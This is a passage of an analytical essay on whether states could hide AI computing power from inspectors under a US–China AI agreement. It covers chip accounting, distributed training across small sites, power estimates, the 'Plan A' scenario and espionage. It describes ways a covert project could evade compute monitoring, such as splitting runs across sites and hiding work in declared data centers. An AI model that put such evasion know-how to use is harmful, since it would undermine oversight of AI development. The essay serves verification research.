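In the last row, the sites share a weakness, which can help the cheater. If inspectors have only a 10% chance of noticing it, checking eight sites gives them no better chance than checking one, because a test that misses it at one site will miss it at the others. Inspectors do better with several unrelated methods, so that a cheater who defeats one still has to defeat the others.

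Sites can also share a weakness that adds to their separate risks. If inspectors have a 20% chance of tracing all eight sites through a common supplier, and otherwise a separate 10% chance of finding each site, they have a 66% chance of finding at least one.

The inspectors' chances depend heavily on whether finding one site exposes the others. If it doesn't, they have only a 0.5% chance of finding at least half the sites. The run could also continue without the lost site, as training did in Google DeepMind's tests after whole groups of chips dropped out. Losing one site in eight would make the remaining work take about 14% longer. Finding that site would give inspectors proof of a violation but wouldn't stop the run.

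The sites must exchange updates, though, so each one holds some evidence of where the others are. An inspector who reached a working site before its operators could cut the connection and erase the records would have a good lead on the other sites. The chance that finding one site exposes the rest is therefore probably well above zero, but no experiment has measured it.

### What division does not remove

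Eight 5 MW sites full of H100s hold 20,000 to 23,500 chips in total, as many as one 40 MW site. They may need 30,000 to 35,000 to make up for the efficiency loss from training across sites. All of these chips would be missing from the sales records, so chip accounting doesn't depend on the size of any building. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips ahead of data centers, partly because distributed training lets many sites act as one. They suggest that even groups of about 5,000 chips may need monitoring, but each site in this example has fewer, about 2,500 to 2,900, or up to 4,400 with the extra chips.

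Splitting the project across sites doesn't reduce the number of people who know about it either. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces, but eight small sites need eight sets of technicians. Not all of the technicians would know what the chips were for, but the researchers who designed the run would, wherever the chips were. If 100 people know and each has a 1% chance of telling inspectors, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective.

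Methods for training across separate sites reduce the traffic between them but don't eliminate it. Douillard reports that in a simulation of eight data centers, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. By Epoch AI's reasoning, a model with ten times as many parameters, trained in the same time on a proportionately larger cluster, needs about 50 times the bandwidth. Ordinary data centers also send each other backups, video and customer files, and nobody seems to have tested whether an outsider could distinguish training updates from this other traffic.

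At declared sites, inspectors could limit the traffic instead of trying to interpret it. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow links could still carry text answers to customers, but the groups could not efficiently exchange training updates.

Reinforcement learning would make a limit on a site's network traffic harder to design, because much of the computing goes into generating practice answers. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by Prime Intellect, the chips that generated answers used four times as much compute as the chips that updated the model. Those answers leave a site as text, as replies to customers do. The site still has to receive new versions of the model, so inspectors would need to limit traffic in both directions.

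### Why a secret project would be different

In some ways, the volunteers' runs were harder than a state's would be. In the Covenant-72B run, strangers might submit false updates, and groups joined and left whenever they liked. A government could choose its sites, install the same chips at all of them and trust its own staff.

A secret team would also lose the advantages of working in the open. Covenant's participants passed their updates through a commercial storage service, at locations visible to everyone on the network. The organizers lengthened the training schedule when fewer groups joined than expected, and changed the settings when progress stalled late in the run. A secret team would have to solve similar problems without outside help, and might have to send people to several sites where it wanted to avoid visitors.

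No one has publicly reported using low-communication training for a run as large as the example's 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 150 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Google's multi-site Gemini runs show that the training of leading models can be split across sites, but Google had its own data centers and no reason to disguise the connections between them. No one was trying to find the sites in any of the published experiments.

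## Models of how much computing power a state could hide

However many buildings a covert project uses, chip accounting can limit its total size. Inspectors start with all the AI chips that factories have made and subtract the ones they can explain:

hidden chips ≤ chips made − chips located − chips proved destroyed

No inspectorate keeps such books yet, so the existing estimates rest on company accounts and analysts' figures.

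### From 20 million to one million

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI assigned 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e to named companies, 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to "other". Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work would trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million not assigned to named companies, and they treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

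Epoch AI's figures measure computing speed in H100 equivalents (H100e), although the units are called chips. One Nvidia Blackwell chip, from the generation between the H100 and Rubin, counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the number of physical chips is smaller than the H100e count.

Epoch AI traced the chips by estimating from financial data, not by following them from the factory. Nvidia says that roughly half of its data center revenue comes from a few giant customers, and financial analysts estimate each one's share. Epoch AI adjusts those shares to fit what the companies report spending, then converts dollars to chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its uncertainty ranges span about a factor of two. An error of 6 or 7% in the 15.7 million figure would be as large as the unaccounted-for million.

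Epoch AI has already made an error of that size. In April 2026 it found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" group, and the correction removed about a million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten's total is close to Epoch AI's separate sales count, so it probably includes the correction.

The step from 4.5 million to one million is a judgment for which Koopmanschap and Barten give no calculation. It requires someone to identify the owners of almost four-fifths of the 4.5 million. Epoch AI expects the "other" group to consist largely of smaller cloud companies, along with businesses that buy their own chips and research bodies such as the American national laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025. Identifying enough of these owners may well be possible, since most would presumably respond to an inspector's inquiry.

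Smuggled chips are probably in the same group, because most of them seem to have passed through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies. The unaccounted million is near the middle of Epoch AI's range for smuggling into China, which is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. A million is therefore a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate for the number of chips with no honest owner on record.

It is not a firm upper limit on what a state could hide, because a known owner can lie. Nvidia couldn't find 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips at the first audit, even though Megaspeed was a known owner. A government can also take over chips that belong to a company in its own country. And many chips that nobody is hiding are not in a working data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months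 to install. That leaves four million in trucks, warehouses and unfinished halls, which inspectors starting a count would also have to find.

Under an agreement between the United States and China, American inspectors would start by treating every AI chip in China as possibly hidden. Official purchases and smuggling together come to the equivalent of 1.4 to 2.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The maximum that China could be hiding would fall as it showed chips to the inspectors.

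### The total has more than doubled since

Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 a year. At that rate, 20.2 million H100e would grow to about 52 million by the end of 2026.

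Epoch AI's list of large data centers, whose sites have 15,700 MW of IT power, gives a rough check. OpenAI's campus in Abilene had about 864 H100e per megawatt in March 2026, and at that ratio the listed sites would hold 13.6 million H100e. If they are 46% of the world's AI computing, about 30 million H100e are running, with a range of 17 to 45 million. With a three-month delay for installation, the growth rate implies about 38 million running in early December, toward the high end of that range.

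If 5% of the total is still unaccounted for, that is now about 2.6 million H100e. The unaccounted-for amount could also have stayed near one million if the new chips went mostly to well-known companies. Either way, chip accounting has to become more accurate every year to detect a hidden cluster of the same size. A cluster of 100,000 H100e was 0.5% of the world total at the end of 2025 and is about 0.2% now.

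### What a single site could hold

Chip accounting limits how much computing power a state could hide in total, and detection limits how much it could hide at one site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100e at one site would be difficult but not impossible. They rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as partly effective at detecting a concealed site of that size and ineffective at detecting one with 10,000 H100e. They based these ratings on reasoning about cooling equipment and power use, not on tests on disguised sites.

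The two limits are compatible. To hide all of the million unaccounted-for H100e, a state would need ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000. It would have to disguise every site successfully, and the larger sites would be harder to disguise, though there would be fewer of them.

### The estimate behind Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to model a state project. In this scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

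In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute (80% range) if it started a year before the deal. The estimate assumes that China runs the effort competently, and that the United States competently carries out the policies in the plan but gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The diversion would still count as a success if American officials strongly suspected it.

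"AI-relevant" leaves out weak chips. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, an earlier scenario from the same group, set the minimum just below the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021.

The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e, before counting the chance that someone discovers the project later. The scenario itself gives the covert project about 500,000. The world in the scenario has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the figures compare as follows:

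| Hidden computing | Share of 200 million H100e |
|---|---|
| Low end of the range: 200,000 H100e | 0.1% |
| Project in the scenario: 500,000 H100e | 0.25% |
| Median before later detection: 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% |
| High end of the range: 2.8 million H100e | 1.4% |

Astral Codex Ten puts the share of chips located at 98.5%, which leaves 1.5%, or 3 million H100e, hidden. This amount is slightly above the high end, so it describes a bad case for inspectors rather than the expected one.

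The world total in the scenario looks a little low. It grows from 52 million to 200 million in two years, roughly doubling each year, which is slower than the recent growth of 2.6 times a year. If the recent rate continued, the total would be about 355 million, and the median share would be 2.7 million H100e.

The assumption of competent enforcement matters more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 1.4 to 8% of the world's AI computing power into China through 2025, so the top of the Plan A range is about the same as the bottom of the smuggling estimate. Some of the difference is reasonable, because smugglers didn't have to hide the chips once they reached China, and an agreement would give inspectors powers that American export officers never had. But the Plan A range would be too low if the United States enforced the deal no better than it enforced its export rules.

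The chips already smuggled could also supply much of a covert project. If they all still worked in 2029, they would make up 0.15 to 0.8% of the scenario's world total. Many would be close to five years old by then, and one critic of the plan expects most AI chips to have failed by that age. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figure is controversial.

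### The power behind 500,000 H100-equivalents

The electricity a project of this size needs depends heavily on which chips it uses. The table uses the chips' 8-bit speed, and its power figures include cooling. CoreWeave's published figures imply 1.47 kW of IT power per H100, almost the same as the 1.45 kW from Nvidia's specifications. Epoch AI estimates 2.08 kW for a B200, a Blackwell chip.

| Chip | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
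|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 170–200 MW | 870–1,020 MW | 2,600–3,100 MW |
| B200 | 100–120 MW | 500–580 MW | 1,500–1,750 MW |
| Rubin | 50–60 MW | 240–280 MW | 730–850 MW |

The scenario's project would draw as much power as one of the largest AI campuses of late 2026 if it used H100s, but it could fit inside one of the two largest American bitcoin mines if it used Rubins. A state hiding chips a year before a deal in 2029 would have a mixture, including some newer than Rubin, but the smuggled ones would be old and inefficient.

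The project would need 24 to 28 sites of 10 MW with Rubins, or 87 to 102 with H100s. Satellites stop detecting sites reliably at about that size. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of finding each site, they would have a 93% chance of finding at least one of 25. Even at 2% per site, they would have a 40% chance. Splitting a project this large among small buildings therefore isn't enough to keep it hidden, unless inspectors who find one site can't trace it to the rest.

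Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e, up from 386,000 a year earlier, while Google DeepMind used 1.58 million and SpaceXAI used 615,000. The scenario's project is therefore a bit smaller than SpaceXAI was then, and the median estimate is close to Google DeepMind's total. OpenAI also used about half of its computing power to serve customers in 2025. A secret project has no customers, so 1.5 million H100e would give it more computing power for research than OpenAI had.

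### Is a small share enough?

The AI Futures Project responds to worries about covert projects by arguing that computing drives progress and a hidden project would have very little of it. About half of the 200 million H100e in the scenario goes to legal research, so the hidden project's 500,000 H100e equals 0.5% of that research total. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's conclusion that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

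The table uses Greenblatt's formula for software progress to check this. It shows how long a hidden project would need to make as much progress as all the legal research computing could make in one unrestricted year.

| Hidden computing | Same number of researchers | One-tenth as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 11 years | 38 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 7 years | 23 years |
| 3 million H100e | 5 years | 17 years |

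So the claim of slow progress holds up fairly well for the scenario's project. It is weaker for a project with 3 million H100e and a full research staff, unless an intelligence explosion needs several such years of progress, which it might. The formula describes companies in 2026, when people still did much of the research. If AI systems do most of it by 2029, the number of researchers will also depend on computing power, and the hidden project would fall further behind.

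So far, the comparison has been between the hidden project and the legal ones. People drafting an agreement that forbids a dangerous capability need to know whether the project could reach that capability at all. With 16-bit numbers at 40% of peak, 500,000 H100s could do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that. A project with 0.25% of the world's chips in 2029 could easily repeat the training runs of 2026, and if a model of that size turned out to be dangerous, the project's small share of chips would not make it safe.

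Better algorithms make this worse, because they get more out of the same hardware. One reader of the scenario assumes that a human brain needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly what an H100 provides. If so, 1.5 million H100e would match the raw computing power of at least 1.5 million brains. The figure for the brain is a guess, and nobody knows how to use chips that efficiently, but the comparison suggests that algorithms could still improve a lot.

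Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, argues that researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. He wants governments to treat advanced AI research like military radar, with security clearances and penalties for spreading results. The group replies that Plan A already tries hard to slow algorithmic progress, and that banning researchers from talking would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. It prefers to let legal computing power grow because, unlike methods, computing power doesn't leak to covert projects.

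According to another reply in that discussion, if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient new method and could run it in secret. Each has more chips and expertise than any outsider. Keeping the method secret would therefore deny it to small groups, but not to the two states most able to hide a large cluster.

How much a published method would help depends on whether it works at small scale. One participant estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and agrees with the plan's claim that a small laboratory is unlikely to overtake everyone. This dependence would limit a project with a few thousand chips much more than one with 500,000.

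Another proposal is to restrict the supply of chips and accept that algorithms will keep improving. One supporter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Each hidden chip would matter more, because 500,000 H100e is 0.25% of a supply of 200 million but 1% of a supply of 50 million. Governments would also have fewer legal chips to seize and redirect if the deal collapsed.

### Would spies find it?

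One critic thinks the worry is exaggerated. He argues that if the United States and China were frightened enough of AI to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, neither would want to build AI secretly. He puts the chance that espionage would expose a secret project at over 70%, and he expects bombing to follow. He also thinks a clever AI in a basement would need factories and robots to become a military threat, and that other countries would notice those.

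Fear alone doesn't remove the temptation to break the agreement, because each government gains an advantage from an AI slightly more powerful than it allows. If both governments are very afraid, they will agree on a lower limit, but each will still be tempted to go a little above it.

The 70% is one person's judgment about a world where governments have already taken drastic steps, and he gives no period for it. If it covers ten years and the risk is constant, the chance of discovery is about 11% a year, but only 3% over a single 100-day training run. Espionage is therefore a much better defense against the scenario's slow project, which needs a decade to overtake the legal ones, than against a state that wants to train one forbidden model and then stop.

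Informants could produce a detection chance of about 70% without exceptional spying. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of talking, 120 people are enough. In a country that punishes leaks severely, the chance per person might be 0.1%, which would require 1,200 people. A project with 500,000 H100e would employ hundreds of researchers and technicians, though many might not know that their work broke an agreement.

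The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040, at the end of its scenario, lie detectors and better monitoring will show that no covert project exists. It is less confident about the beginning of the scenario, without those inventions, but still considers discovery of a project this size very likely.

### Why chips are easier to track than buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because training can be distributed across several sites. Better hardware also lets the same computing power fit in a smaller building, but each chip still has its own entry in the records.

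Such records are possible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. If this tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of sites.

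A state could not realistically hide a frontier chip factory at present, because the plants are too large and complex. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to become feasible if weaker chips become good enough for a state to break an agreement with them. Even then, the factory would be larger than the secret data center it supplied, so inspectors would lose the ability to detect the data center first.

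Hidden computing power is harder to estimate in China because the country has its own chip industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. American inspectors couldn't check Huawei's chips against Nvidia's or TSMC's current sales records. They would need to be inside the Chinese factories, and for chips made before the deal they would depend on Chinese records.

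The accounts would also have to be accurate to within 0.25% for inspectors to notice 500,000 H100e missing from 200 million. Old chips alone could cause a larger error. If the world total doubles each year, chips more than five years old make up about 3% of everything ever sold, and many of them will have broken or been scrapped. Without proof of destruction, inspectors couldn't tell a scrapped chip from a hidden one.

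Rodriguez and Cox are more optimistic. In podcast notes summarizing the case for Plan A, they write that about 99% of AI-relevant computing sits in large data centers that owners could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new one. The 99% may be too high, since Epoch AI thinks sites below 100 MW could hold a significant share of the total. Even if the figure is right, the remaining 1% is 2 million H100e in the scenario.

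Chip accounting can show that 500,000 H100e are missing but not where they are. Baker and colleagues and *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack and colleagues (2025) add ways to find them. Both include challenge inspections, which are visits to suspect sites that have not been declared, along with whistleblower protection and staff interviews. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, and five include whistleblower protection. Only Scher and Thiergart and the MIRI draft also propose monitoring where AI researchers work, which could reveal a project housed in ordinary-looking buildings.

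These methods work best together. Missing chips give inspectors the credible evidence that nuclear inspectors often lacked when they wanted a special inspection, and an informant can tell them where to look. Vibration or noise sensors could then help confirm that an underground site is running, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider them useless for searching a whole country because the sensors must be close to the target.

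### Large states, companies and small states

Most actors already cannot afford the largest projects. Epoch AI puts the price of recent Nvidia racks, including networking, at under $50,000 per Blackwell chip, or at most $20,000 per H100e. At $20,000 each, 10,000 H100e would cost $200 million, 100,000 would cost $2 billion and 500,000 would cost $10 billion, excluding buildings and power. Smugglers charge more. The order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million came to $50,000 each, and 500,000 at that price would cost $25 billion.

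The United States and China can afford this, and they control the officials who would normally report it. The Plan A estimate covers only Chinese cheating, but China would have at least as much reason to worry about American cheating, because the same percentage of hidden chips would be a much bigger risk for China. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners had more than 70% of the world's AI computing, or over 14 million H100e, while Chinese companies had officially bought 1.12 million. If each side could hide 1.5% of its chips, the Americans could hide at least 210,000 H100e and the Chinese about 17,000, or up to about 40,000 with smuggled chips included.

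A company acting alone could hide less computing power than a state. It must get power, staff and chips in a country whose government could prosecute it, and a listed company has to explain billions of dollars of spending to its auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so the companies they rent from would notice a large undeclared cluster. A company could more easily hide work inside its own declared data centers. Google had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. If inspectors overlooked 1% of the work on them, those 50,000 H100e could do a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

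Small states have no advanced chip industry, so nearly every chip they hold appears first in a foreign company's sales records. Many buy openly. Nvidia says about 15% of its data center revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that foreign governments support. That revenue came mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Companies own most of these chips, so inspectors can check the owners' accounts as well as the seller's.

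A project of 500,000 H100e would be hard to fit into a small country. Even with Rubin chips, it would draw 240 to 280 MW, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data centers. A project of 10,000 H100e would draw 5 or 6 MW with Rubin chips and cost about as much as two or three fighter jets. It would be 0.02% of the world's AI computing power in late 2026, far too little for anyone to notice it missing from current accounts.
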